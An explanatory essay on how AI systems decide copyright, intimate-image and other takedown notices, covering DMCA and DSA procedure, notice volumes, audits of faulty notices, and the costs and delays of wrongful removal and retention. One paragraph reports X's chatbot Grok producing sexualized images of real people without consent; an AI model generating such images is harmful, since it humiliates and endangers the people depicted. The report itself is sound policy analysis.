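# Wrongful Removal and Wrongful Retention: How AI Systems Should Weigh Errors When They Decide Takedown Notices

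## How takedown notices work and where AI enters

A takedown notice is a complaint that asks an online platform to remove material on the grounds that it violates the complainant's rights. The claimant is the person or firm making the complaint, whether directly or through someone else. The uploader is the person whose material the notice targets. Notices concern pirated films, copied photographs, counterfeit goods, sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, and accusations that the accused person says are false. Large platforms receive so many notices that software now does much of the work, with some programs searching for copies and writing notices and others deciding how to respond.

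An AI adjudicator is a classifier, language model or agent that decides takedown notices or recommends decisions. It can err by removing material the claimant had no right to have removed, or by leaving up material the claimant had a right to have removed. Both errors occur within a procedure that predates AI adjudicators and comes mostly from US copyright law.

### One copyright notice, step by step

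Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, a platform owes no money damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes infringing material when copyright owners complain and meets some further conditions. This protection, called the "safe harbor," is optional, and the U.S. Copyright Office notes in its guide to the procedure, *Section 512 of Title 17*, that no platform is ever obliged to comply with a notice. Refusing has also carried less legal risk since March 2026, when the Supreme Court in *Cox v. Sony* narrowed the circumstances in which a company is liable for its users' infringements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

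Suppose that a photographer finds one of her pictures on a stranger's page at a hosting site. She writes to the agent whom the site has designated to receive notices. Under the statute, which appears in govinfo's *Title 17*, her notice must contain substantially the following:

- her signature, or that of someone with authority to act for her;
- the identity of the copyrighted work;
- the identity of the copy, with enough information for the site to find it (in practice, usually a URL);
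- her contact details;
- a statement that she believes in good faith that neither the owner, nor the owner's agent, nor the law authorizes the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she has authority to act for the owner.

The photographer does not have to include proof. She need not attach the original file or have registered the picture, and she states under penalty of perjury only that she is authorized to act for the owner, not that the stranger's use infringes. The words "the law" matter because US law permits some copying as fair use, for instance in criticism, news reporting or teaching, and such use does not infringe even if the photographer never agreed to it.

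Once it has a compliant notice, the site must act "expeditiously" to remove the picture or block access to it. The statute doesn't set a deadline in hours, and the Copyright Office expects large platforms to act faster than small ones. The site has to take reasonable steps to tell the uploader only after the removal, so the uploader's first chance to object comes when the picture is already down.

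The uploader can accept the removal or send a counter-notice, a formal reply that asks the site to restore the material. It requires more of its sender than the original notice did. The uploader must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal resulted from mistake or misidentification, so here the threat of perjury does extend to the merits. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, which makes it easy for the photographer to sue.

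The site passes the counter-notice to the photographer. Unless she reports that she has filed a lawsuit, the site has to restore the picture between 10 and 14 business days after it received the counter-notice. Even an obviously mistaken removal therefore lasts at least two weeks after the uploader's counter-notice, unless the photographer withdraws her claim sooner.

Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation, either that material infringes or that a site removed it by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to those harmed because the platform relied on it. Because the misrepresentation must be knowing, a claimant who sincerely but carelessly targets the wrong page owes nothing under this section. Repeated notices can also lead a platform to close an uploader's account, because a platform that wants the safe harbor must have a policy for closing the accounts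 of repeat infringers.

A search engine removes its link to a page but leaves the page itself in place. Google says it often has no way to contact the page's owner. It alerts owners who have registered with its Search Console service and sends copies of qualifying notices to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard. An owner who checks neither may never learn why visitors stopped coming.

### What other claimants must show

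Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so the person in it usually cannot use section 512. This gap matters most for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or AI-generated sexual images of a person published without that person's consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives the person shown a separate route, which does not depend on whether the image copies another one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the notice must include the image's location, a signature, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that the publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image.

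Trademark claimants must show that they hold rights in a mark and that somebody is using it in a way likely to confuse buyers about where goods come from. Defamation claimants must show that a false statement of fact harms their reputation. Complaints about personal data rest chiefly on European law, under which people can ask a search engine to drop results about them that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search engine must weigh each request against the public's interest in finding the information.

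Claimants sometimes file the wrong kind of request. Google reports refusing a copyright request from a person who wanted court proceedings removed from its search results and argued that her own name was copyrightable.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) handles all these complaints through one procedure. Article 16 covers every kind of illegal content and requires a notice to explain its reasons, give the URL, identify the sender and declare good faith (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*). Article 17 entitles the uploader to a statement of reasons, which must disclose whether the platform used automated means, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain.

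### Five billion links a year

Google Search received requests to remove 345 million URLs in 2014, according to *The Rise of the Robo Notice*. In 2025 it received requests for more than five billion, or close to 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, counted another 5.25 billion in 2026 up to November 28. One notice can list thousands of URLs. The 3.4 billion URLs that arrived between early May and late November 2026 came in 11.9 million notices, an average of about 286 per notice.

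A few senders account for most of the traffic. Link-Busters, a firm that works for book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion URLs in 2025. In late September 2026 it sent almost exactly 10 million URLs on most days, but on October 4 it sent 481, and nobody outside the firm seems to know why.

Many of the links lead to pages that Google has never indexed. Such links made up about 35% of the 2025 total, and their share had reached 54% by November 2026, largely because of notices from Aylo, Pornhub's parent company. Google accepts these notices to keep the pages out of its results later. But if Google has never crawled a page, it may have no stored copy to compare with the claimant's work. Unless its system fetches the page, Google has to decide based on the address, the claim and what it knows about the sender.

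Google removed 54% of the URLs reported in 2025. Excluding unindexed pages and the 8% that someone had already reported, it removed about 95% and took no action on the rest. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* reports that Bing removed 99.71% of 254.7 million URLs in the first half of 2026, after a preliminary review had screened out some defective requests. Rates this high could mean that nearly all notices were sound or that nobody checked them. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* describes some services that received few notices, often looked closely at the material, and said they rejected more than half. These services may well have received worse notices, however.

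### Where software acts

Software is first used to find copies. Enforcement firms run bots that collect the addresses of pirate pages and sometimes predict those addresses before the pages appear in a search engine. Platforms also supply tools. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool* describes a service that detects new uploads of videos the owner has already had taken down and lets the owner request removals in bulk.

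A firm with a list of addresses can write its notices mostly by filling in a template, so it hardly needs AI for that step. Language models matter more to people without legal training. They can help someone write an honest complaint, but they can also make an unfounded one sound plausible. Sekwenz and colleagues tested the honest use with 450 participants. Each went through a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and chose the legal provision that an illegal post violated. Some participants worked unaided, some saw a single suggestion with a short rationale, and some saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each assisted participant received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other. When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than people who saw one suggestion.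 The single suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote, and sometimes made them worse than those of unaided participants. The posts involved hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales, so the result applies to copyright or privacy complaints only by analogy.

Platforms can check a notice's form more easily than its merit. A simple program can detect a signature and a working URL, but judging merit means deciding whether the claim is right. Google lists its grounds for refusal, including missing information, failure to find the material, misuse of the process and fair use, but publishes little about how it applies them. TorrentFreak guesses that an algorithm approves requests unless something is clearly wrong. Ten years ago, some platforms already used automated triage to set aside risky notices for human review, most often notices from individuals.

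Software also handles appeals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of content moderation, describes language models that summarize evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. Some appeals seem to involve no human reviewer. In October 2026 an automated tool belonging to Media Nov Records, a company about a year old, made a copyright claim on the musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube's automated system removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which retells Gault's original report, *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (2026). Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of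 a reporter's email.

### Matching systems, classifiers, language models and agents

People call all of this software AI, but the programs differ in what they can know.

A matching system compares an upload with reference files and reports whether they are the same. YouTube's Content ID, the best-known example, handled 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. YouTube runs it alongside the section 512 procedure and opens it to only a few thousand vetted rightsholders. Google acknowledges in its *Transparency Report* that Content ID misses brief excerpts and videos altered to evade detection. Content ID also cannot tell whether the uploader holds a license or whether the person who supplied the reference file owns the work, so a single bad file can produce thousands of false claims. Matching is also spreading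 beyond copyright. YouTube now detects AI-simulated singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Since August 2026 it has also listed privacy complaints about AI likenesses on the same screen as Content ID matches, as Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*.

A classifier learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories, and it usually returns a score. One built for takedown notices might use the sender's record, the targeted site and the wording of the claim to estimate a probability of 0.8 that the notice is well founded. Such tools are fast and cheap to run, but Kath and colleagues point out that classifiers need thousands of hand-labeled examples and handle context poorly.

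A language model can read a notice, apply the rule it invokes and write out its reasons. Running a large model on every case costs too much, so platforms tend to save it for cases that smaller models handle badly. A model may also lean toward removal or retention before anyone has chosen a policy. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which some models, such as Flan-T5, labeled too little text as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labeled too much. Those models are several generations old and abusive language is a different task, but a platform that adopts a model for notices would do well to test it for a similar lean.

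An agent is a language model that can call tools and look things up before it answers. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that checks evidence such as the age of a web domain, the history of a page and patterns of payment. It fetches only what it needs and marks each type of evidence as benign, inconclusive or suspicious. An agent may not use its tools well, however. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests this with moderation tickets on a simulated forum, where the agent chooses among eight verdicts, including escalation. In some tickets innocent activity looks like spam, so an agent that relies on appearances will get them wrong. In Shokin's case, an agent could have found that the recording was several years older than the company claiming it. That would have been a reason to doubt the claim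 but not proof that it was false, since companies do buy old catalogs.

All of these systems will leave some notices in doubt. A match may be exact but the license unknown, a classifier may return a score of 0.6, or an agent may search everywhere and find nothing. Platforms can send doubtful cases to human reviewers, but reviewers can handle only so many. If software had been unsure about one in a hundred of the links that Google received in 2025, people would have had to examine about 137,000 of them every day. For cases reviewers can't reach, the system must either remove the material or leave it up, which raises the question of which way it should err when it is unsure.

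## What counts as a wrongful removal or a wrongful retention

Before anyone can say which way an unsure system should lean, they need a test for when it has made a mistake. This table sets the two possible errors, wrongful removal and wrongful retention, beside the two correct outcomes:

| | Claimant has a right to removal | Claimant has no such right |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removes the material | Rightful removal | Wrongful removal |
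| Platform leaves it up | Wrongful retention | Rightful retention |

Engineers who treat "remove" as the positive answer call a wrongful removal a false positive and a wrongful retention a false negative.

Both definitions depend on whether a court with all the facts, and with the paperwork in order, would find this claimant entitled to the removal of this material. They don't depend on the quality of the notice, the honesty of its sender or the care the platform took. A decision can therefore be wrongful without being unlawful. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* explained in 2020 that US law shields a platform from money damages when it removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out not to infringe.

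### Faults that are not errors in themselves

A claimant who is entitled to a removal can still send a notice with a formal defect, such as a missing signature. The defect is more serious if the notice fails to identify the work or the material. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) point out in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that such a notice does not give the platform legal knowledge of the infringement. The platform can therefore lawfully ignore it, even though the material may infringe.

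A wrong match, where the notice lists one work but links to another, usually means the claimant has no rights in the linked work, but there are exceptions. In 2013 an enforcement firm acting for Paramount listed the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* and linked to *Anchorman*, which Paramount also owns. If that copy was unauthorized, Paramount was entitled to its removal, so removing it was correct even though the notice named the wrong film. The same year BPI, the British record industry's trade association, listed music by the singer Usher and linked to a film called *The House of Usher*. BPI had no rights in the film, so removing it at BPI's request would have been wrongful even if the file was a pirate copy, though the harm would then have been slight because the uploader had no right to publish the film either.

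Platforms also have their own rules, which often forbid things the law allows. Suppose a moderator reviews a copyright notice about a video, finds no infringement, but removes the video for nudity. The platform has rejected the notice and enforced its own rule. It may have misapplied that rule, but the claimant's rights had nothing to do with the outcome. Researchers who only count missing material can't distinguish such removals from copyright takedowns. In a 2021 review of the evidence, Erickson and Kretschmer describe their own study of 1,839 music-video parodies uploaded in 2012. Four years later, 40.8% had disappeared, and copyright notices explained only some of the losses.

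### Four hard cases

A defective notice can target a real pirate copy. Suppose a novelist finds her book on a file-sharing site and sends a takedown notice but forgets to sign it. Removing the book is correct. Leaving it up is a wrongful retention, though the site may have broken no law, and the site can fix the problem by asking her for the signature. If she instead left out the file's address, the site may be unable to find the file. Leaving the book up is still a wrongful retention, but a better adjudicator wouldn't have prevented it, so an auditor should record what information the system had.

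Suppose a film studio sends a complete notice against a newspaper review that quotes a few lines of dialogue. If the quotation is fair use, granting the notice is an error, even if the studio sent it sincerely. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that claimants must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that a claimant who honestly concludes the use is unfair is not liable, even if a court later disagrees. Real notices do target reviews. *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) cites a 2012 news report that an anti-piracy group had asked Google to remove film reviews in *The Guardian* and *The Independent*. When fair use is a close call, nobody knows the right outcome until a court rules, so an honest audit would mark the case as disputed.

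When a work is protected in one country and free in another, wrongful removals and retentions have to be counted country by country. A novel whose author died in 1960 is free where copyright lasts 50 years after the author's death and protected where it lasts 70. A platform that removes it worldwide commits a wrongful removal where the term is 50 years, and one that keeps it up worldwide commits a wrongful retention where the term is 70. A platform can avoid both errors by blocking the novel only where copyright still applies. Google processes copyright requests from everywhere under the formalities of US law, according to Erickson and Kretschmer, but using the same formalities for every request does not determine which country's copyright term applies.

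When a notice names a page that does not exist, neither error is possible at the time, because there is no material to remove or keep. These notices do distort statistics, because a platform that counts them as refusals will look stricter about notices than it is. They can also cause an error later: if Google has blocked an unindexed address in advance and lawful material then appears there, the block becomes a wrongful removal, even though no one has looked at the material.

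### What law students found in 1,826 requests

Urban and colleagues tried to measure how many real notices were faulty. They obtained every notice that Lumen, the public archive of notices, had received between May and October 2013. These 288,675 notices contained 108,331,663 requests, each normally to remove one link. Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests, and members of Google's program for trusted bulk senders sent 95.4% of them.

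The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from this pool. They and a team of law students at Berkeley examined each one by hand, using a detailed instruction book, and the researchers spot-checked the students' work. The reviewers recorded who had sent the request and what kind of site it targeted, and compared the claimed work with the material at the link. When they couldn't be sure, they assumed the claimant was right. In 26% of cases, for example, the material was gone by the time they looked, so they treated the request as valid unless something else was wrong with it.

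In 4.2% of requests, the material clearly did not match the claimed work, which projects to about 4.5 million requests across the full pool. Many of these mismatches seemed to come from crude keyword searches. A notice for the HBO series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*, and one for a song by the band The Bees pointed to a documentary about bees. Another, sent for Microsoft, pointed to the 397th page of a site's search results, which listed nothing by Microsoft.

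Other faults made 28.4% of requests questionable. The largest group, 15.4% of all requests, may not have complied with the statute. In most of these, the reviewers could not tell which work was allegedly infringed or which material the claimant wanted removed. The material was typically unclear because the link led to a page listing many files. In 7.3% of all requests, the reviewers saw a possible fair use, such as a remix, a mashup or a cover version. In 2.3%, the complaint seemed to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

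The researchers also searched the full pool for requests aimed at four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. They found nearly 74,000, about 78% of them sent by a single enforcement firm, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, which had evidently not updated its list of targets.

Because bulk senders swamped everyone else in the main sample, the team drew a second one, of 1,732 requests, from those sent to Google Image Search. Here the senders were mostly individuals and small businesses. One woman in Sweden, to whom the authors gave the pseudonym Ella Miller, had sent 52.9% of the sample. Most of her requests concerned forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, and none made a proper copyright claim. With her requests included, 70.2% of the sample was questionable. Without them the figure was 36.8%, and the faults differed from those of the bulk senders:

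| Fault (one request can have several) | Main sample, nearly all Web Search | Image Search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Formal defect, chiefly unclear identification | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Subject matter doubtful for a copyright claim | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Claimant may not own the work | not given | 6.1% |
| Work probably in the public domain | not given | 1.0% |
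| Any questionable feature | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Small senders usually made clear what they wanted removed, but they often had no copyright claim to it. Some wanted to remove photographs of themselves that someone else had probably taken. A French theme park objected to an old image because the park had since changed its branding. An AI adjudicator that only checks whether a link leads to the named work would catch many of the bulk senders' mistakes but miss most of the small senders' mistakes.

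### What software can count

Seng studied more notices in less depth, using software to parse three million that Google received between 2011 and 2015. Over that period, the yearly number of requests in Lumen rose from 3.8 million to 565 million. Almost all the notices contained the required signatures and sworn statements, but the information a platform needs in order to act was more often missing or wrong. At least 5.5% of notices lacked a description of the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained empty requests, misidentified the infringing site or gave dead links.

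Seng's figures are shares of notices, each of which may list thousands of links, so they can't be compared directly with Urban and colleagues' shares of requests. They also measure something narrower, because a program can find an empty field or a dead link in millions of notices but can't determine whether a video is a parody. A missing description is a formal defect, and a dead link leaves nothing to remove, so neither of Seng's main figures is a rate of wrongful removal. They do suggest that senders reliably complete the parts of a notice that a template can fill in, but make far more errors in the parts that require someone to look at the target. Seng proposes that senders validate their links before submitting them, and that platforms put those who persistently fail to do so in a slower queue.

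### The dispute over "nearly 30%"

Urban and colleagues reported as their main result that nearly 30% of requests were of questionable validity, and the press quickly repeated the number. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reported that the researchers had reviewed more than 108 million requests. It argued that Google must have granted most of the questionable ones, since it acted on 97.5% of requests. Karaganis, who co-wrote the study, told the site that Google "probably over removes content."

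A long rebuttal, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, soon appeared on a copyright blog at Nova Southeastern University. Some of its objections are weak. One is that the team read 1,826 requests rather than 108 million, but the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the pool. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The team applied the worst case, 2.29 points, to every result, which gave a range of 2 to 7 million mismatched requests. At *p* = 4.2%, the margin is about 0.9 points and the range is roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million. Another objection is that the team should have redrawn the Image Search sample once it saw how many requests came from one person. A new draw would probably have contained just as many, because she sent about half the traffic. It was better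 to report the results with and without her, as the team did.

The blog's objection about scope is stronger. Nearly all the requests went to Google Web Search, and the authors warned that the sample was not representative of notices in general. Google also helped fund the work. The authors disclosed this and say that no funder reviewed the methods or results, but a finding that many notices are faulty suits a company that wants fewer of them. The blog's comparison with Google's removal rate, then above 97%, is weaker evidence than the blog supposes, because a platform that approves nearly everything will approve bad notices along with good ones.

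The blog's strongest objection is that the headline figure combines clerical slips with abuse. It also disputes the fair use category, because a remix normally needs the original owner's permission and a cover version needs a license. The authors had said that they flagged only features favoring fair use and could not carry out a full analysis. That would have been a large undertaking. The blog notes that a judge took 213 pages to analyze 48 claims of fair use in a dispute involving Georgia State University.

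The Copyright Office reached a similar view in 2020. It cited the study's combined figure of 31%, which covers mismatched and questionable requests and counts any overlap once, but did not accept it as the true rate of bad notices. It noted that a few careless senders could account for much of the figure, that some mismatches involved two works with the same owner, and that more than two-thirds of the requests targeted torrent or file-search sites, where infringement is common. Critics on the other side thought the Office discounted the problem too quickly. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The US Copyright Office Section 512 Study* (2020) called its attitude to fair use "cavalier and largely dismissive." A few weeks after publishing its report, the Office told two senators that abusive notices deserved priority, according to Project DisCo, a technology-industry blog.

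Some of the disagreement comes from treating "questionable" as if it meant "wrongfully removed." The reviewers judged notices, but a wrongful removal happens only when a platform takes down material that the claimant had no right to have removed. In 10.6% of requests, the target was hard to identify. For example, a record label might report a torrent page that lists fifty files, one of them its own album. Its claim to that album is valid, but removing the page from search results also hides the other 49 files, and whether that is wrongful depends on what they are. Notices questioned because of possible fair use or a poor description of the work may also turn out to target infringing material.

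There could also be more errors than the figures suggest. The reviewers gave claimants the benefit of the doubt whenever a page had vanished, and Google did not share with Lumen some of the requests it had refused. In the Image Search sample, Google removed 58.8% of the links, and 70.2% of the requests were questionable. Even if Google granted all of the other 29.8%, at least 29% must have been both questionable and granted. Some of those removals may still have been deserved, for instance if a post that Miller reported under copyright law really was defamatory.

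This uncertainty carries over to the base rate an AI adjudicator would face, meaning the share of incoming notices that are well founded. In the main sample, the base rate is about 96% if only outright mismatches count as unfounded, and 69% if every notice in doubt does too. The results also don't show how often Google refused valid requests, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of wrongful retention.

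### How far the old figures still apply

All these percentages predate language models that could write a notice. The 108 million requests that Urban and colleagues collected over six months are about as many as Google received in eight days of 2025. Link-Busters, which sent 1,709 of the requests aimed at dead sites in 2013, reported more than three billion URLs in 2025. Its accuracy, and that of other senders, may have changed as output grew.

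Later work has mostly added detail to the earlier findings. According to the Copyright Evidence database, a peer-reviewed analysis of the two samples appeared in 2017 with the same broad results, 31% for Web Search and 70% for Image Search. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019) covers complaints about more than a billion URLs and examines who complains, which domains they target and whether the content stays online. Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since platforms introduced structured web forms, though Urban and colleagues found that the forms fixed missing signatures but did little about unclear links. Google's account in the American Bar Association's *Beyond DMCA* supports the older finding that small senders make proportionately more mistakes.

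Most of the more recent numbers come from the platforms. Google took no action on about 5% of the indexed, non-duplicate URLs reported to it in 2025, and WordPress.com publishes the share of notices it rejects. These figures record the platforms' decisions, so they can't be used to check whether those decisions were right. Researchers have audited YouTube's Content ID, but that system matches files and doesn't rule on notices. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 exercise on current traffic, with trained people opening a random sample of links and comparing them with the claims. Until someone does, a platform that needs a base rate for its own notices will have to measure it.

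## What each error costs, and who pays

An AI adjudicator could make both errors equally often and still do most of its harm through one of them. An auditor would count a deleted parody and a sexual image left online as one mistake each. But the parodist may get the video back in two weeks, while the person in the image may never learn who has kept a copy.

### What a wrongful removal costs

When material is wrongly removed, the uploader loses the material, its audience and any income that audience would have brought. People who would have seen it lose access too, though they rarely find out because nothing shows that a page used to be there. Sometimes the material was evidence, such as a video of an arrest or an old article about a fraud, and its removal also harms people who need it later.

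Account penalties add to the damage. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X handles reports by posting 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women from ten new accounts. They reported 25 images as copyright infringements and 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted them. In the other group, it removed no images in three weeks and penalized no accounts. Each suspended account had received only five notices, so a musician with five lawful songs under complaint could be suspended just as quickly if X believed the claimant.

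The platform that wrongly removes material bears little of the harm. According to a 2021 review of research on over-removal by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, granting a request without questioning it is the cheapest and least risky course for a company, particularly a small one with no lawyers. The review also summarizes a French government survey on wrongful blocking. About a third of French internet users had shared other people's audio or video, 13% of those had had an upload blocked, and 58% of the blocked group had challenged the latest decision. More than half of those challenges succeeded, which projects to over 700,000 people. This figure leaves out anyone who gave up without a challenge, and it includes uploads that platforms blocked without a notice from a claimant.

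### What uploaders do after a notice

A removal can also suppress speech that nobody complained about if the uploader posts less afterwards, which legal scholars call a chilling effect. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, studied 5.2 million tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices from copyright bots. On average, the accounts' daily output had been rising before the notice and fell afterwards. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society puts the drop in tweets at 3.2%.

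The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares what people did after an event with the trend before it. But people may attract complaints during an unusually busy spell and would have posted less afterwards anyway. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of deleted comments in a Reddit debating forum, addressed this problem with a comparison group whose offending comments had stayed up slightly longer. The comparison showed that at least one apparent effect, longer comments after a deletion, was spurious. The Twitter result also relies on a count of tweets, which can't separate the lawful posts that disappeared from the pirated clips that some accounts presumably stopped posting, as copyright law intends.

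Surveys suggest a much larger effect. Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, asked about 1,300 people to imagine that they or a friend had received a takedown notice. Of these, 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had made, and 75% said they would be less likely to write about certain topics. People often overstate how they would react to an imagined threat, so the 3.2% drop in real tweets is probably a better guide to the size of the effect. Penney's comparisons between groups may be more reliable. Notices seemed to deter women and poorer people most, and telling people about their legal rights reduced the effect.

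Software now sends many of these messages, so it matters whether people react differently to a machine. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. It counted users as self-censoring if their posting fell more sharply than that of about 95% of users, and as complying if they neither self-censored nor kept breaking the rules. Users complied most and self-censored least when a bot announced the removal, and they self-censored most after messages from a moderating team's shared account. Bots may handle more routine cases, though, which could explain some of the difference. The results also may not apply to copyright claims, which are much more frightening than Reddit rules.

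Unfair removals may also make people behave worse. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015) paired users whose first five posts were of similar quality. In each pair, moderators had deleted at least four of one user's posts and at most one of the other's. The users who had lost most of their posts wrote worse ones afterwards. The effect was small, and the study looked at comment sections, but it suggests that wrongful removals harm the platform too.

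### What a wrongful retention costs

When a platform leaves up a pirated film or a counterfeit listing, the claimant loses sales, and people who buy the counterfeit may lose their money. The platform risks a lawsuit. The losses are harder to measure when the claim is about a person's body or reputation.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of these, 22.6% said that somebody had taken, made or shared a nude or sexual image of them without consent, or had threatened to share one. Women and men reported this equally often, but women reported greater harm. The most common effects were on mental health, and respondents also reported fear, shame and ruined relationships. Some people reported little or no effect, so a platform can't infer the size of the harm from the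 kind of image alone.

Figures from people who seek help are grimmer, as one would expect. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline had 4,390 direct contacts in 2025, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. Clients reported the worsening of an existing mental health condition in 225 cases, suicidal thoughts in 50 and disrupted work in 36. Qiwei and colleagues note that some victims of this abuse have killed themselves and others have been killed because of it.

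A fake image can do similar harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults said that deepfake nudes hurt the people they depict, and describes victims' humiliation and loss of control even when the whole image is synthetic. The legal definition can be too narrow to cover all of these harms. The UK helpline handled 39 reports of "culturally sensitive" images, such as a picture of a bareheaded woman who normally wears a hijab, which fall outside the UK's definition of an intimate image. If no other law gives her a right to removal, a platform that keeps the picture up has not wrongfully retained it, even if the picture hurts her badly.

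### Four complaints compared

The table shows who is harmed by each error in four common kinds of complaint. In all four, the platform can't be certain whether the claimant is right.

| Complaint | Cost of a wrongful removal | Cost of a wrongful retention |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated film | An uploader with a license loses views and income; one without a license loses almost nothing | The studio loses sales to viewers who would have paid |
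| Parody of a film | The parodist loses an audience, and viewers lose a comment on the film | Usually small, since few people watch a parody instead of the original; the owner may lose a license fee |
| Intimate image | A consenting adult performer loses lawful work and perhaps income | The person shown suffers humiliation, fear and sometimes danger |
| News report its subject calls defamatory | The public loses true information, and the reporter loses readers | The subject loses reputation, and perhaps a job, over a false accusation |

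The studio's loss grows fastest just after the film's release, when most people who would pay for it want to see it. Money can make up for that loss if the studio can find an uploader who is able to pay. If dozens of other sites offer the same film, one more link adds little to the loss. A parody loses viewers for as long as it is down. If it mocks a 40-year-old film, most of them may still want to watch it when the platform restores it, but people will have lost interest in a parody of this week's trailer.

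Intimate images spread by copying. The UK helpline most often found its clients' images on general pornography sites, and it has to report the same picture repeatedly as it moves between sites. In a trial on X, Qiwei and colleagues reported one copy of a picture and found that X left a duplicate up even when the same account had posted both. Sites and communities also reappear after they are closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) cites earlier research on the site MrDeepfakes, which grew after Reddit closed its deepfakes forum. One request to a chatbot can now both make and publish an image. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou examined about 50,000 public conversations in which X's chatbot Grok had produced a picture, and judged that around 3% contained a sexualized image of a real person made without consent.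 Private individuals were 22.7% of the targets. The UK helpline got more than 94% of the images it reported taken down, but up to 1,500 stayed online. Removal can stop new people from finding an image, but it can't retrieve copies that others have saved.

For the news report, both errors do their damage in the first few days and are hard to undo. Most readers of a false accusation see it before any correction, and a true report does most of its good in the same period. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, which hosts Lumen, says Lumen has found many wrongful requests aimed at local news pages. Losing a local story is serious because often no other outlet has covered it.

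### How long illegal material stays online

The DSA requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database, with the dates when the material was posted and when the platform acted. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 records of material that five platforms had themselves classed as illegal. There are about half a million of these records, roughly 80% of them from YouTube.

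They fitted a curve to each platform's delays, on which the share of items still online after *t* days is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average delay. The last column of this table applies the formula to 30 days:

| Platform | Average delay τ | Still online after 30 days, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | under 1% |
| Facebook | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 80% |
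| YouTube | 286 days | 90% |

The curves understate the longest delays, so the true averages are probably longer. Delays also varied by the kind of material. On YouTube, the average delay was 276 days for copyright violations, 36 for defamation and 2,362 (more than six years) for privacy violations. TikTok took an average of six days to remove non-consensual intimate images.

To see what such delays do, the researchers simulated a social network of 10,006 accounts, connected by about 1.8 million follower links from Twitter data. At each step, the simulated users posted something new, reshared an item from their feeds or did nothing. About 1% of new posts were illegal, and each of these had a fixed chance of removal per step, set to match a chosen average delay. Removed posts disappeared from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times at each delay setting and 70 times with no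 removal.

When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal material in feeds, its views and the number of people who saw it by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, views and viewers fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal barely reduced the amount of illegal material in circulation. Of the five platforms, only TikTok and Facebook had average delays shorter than 46 days.

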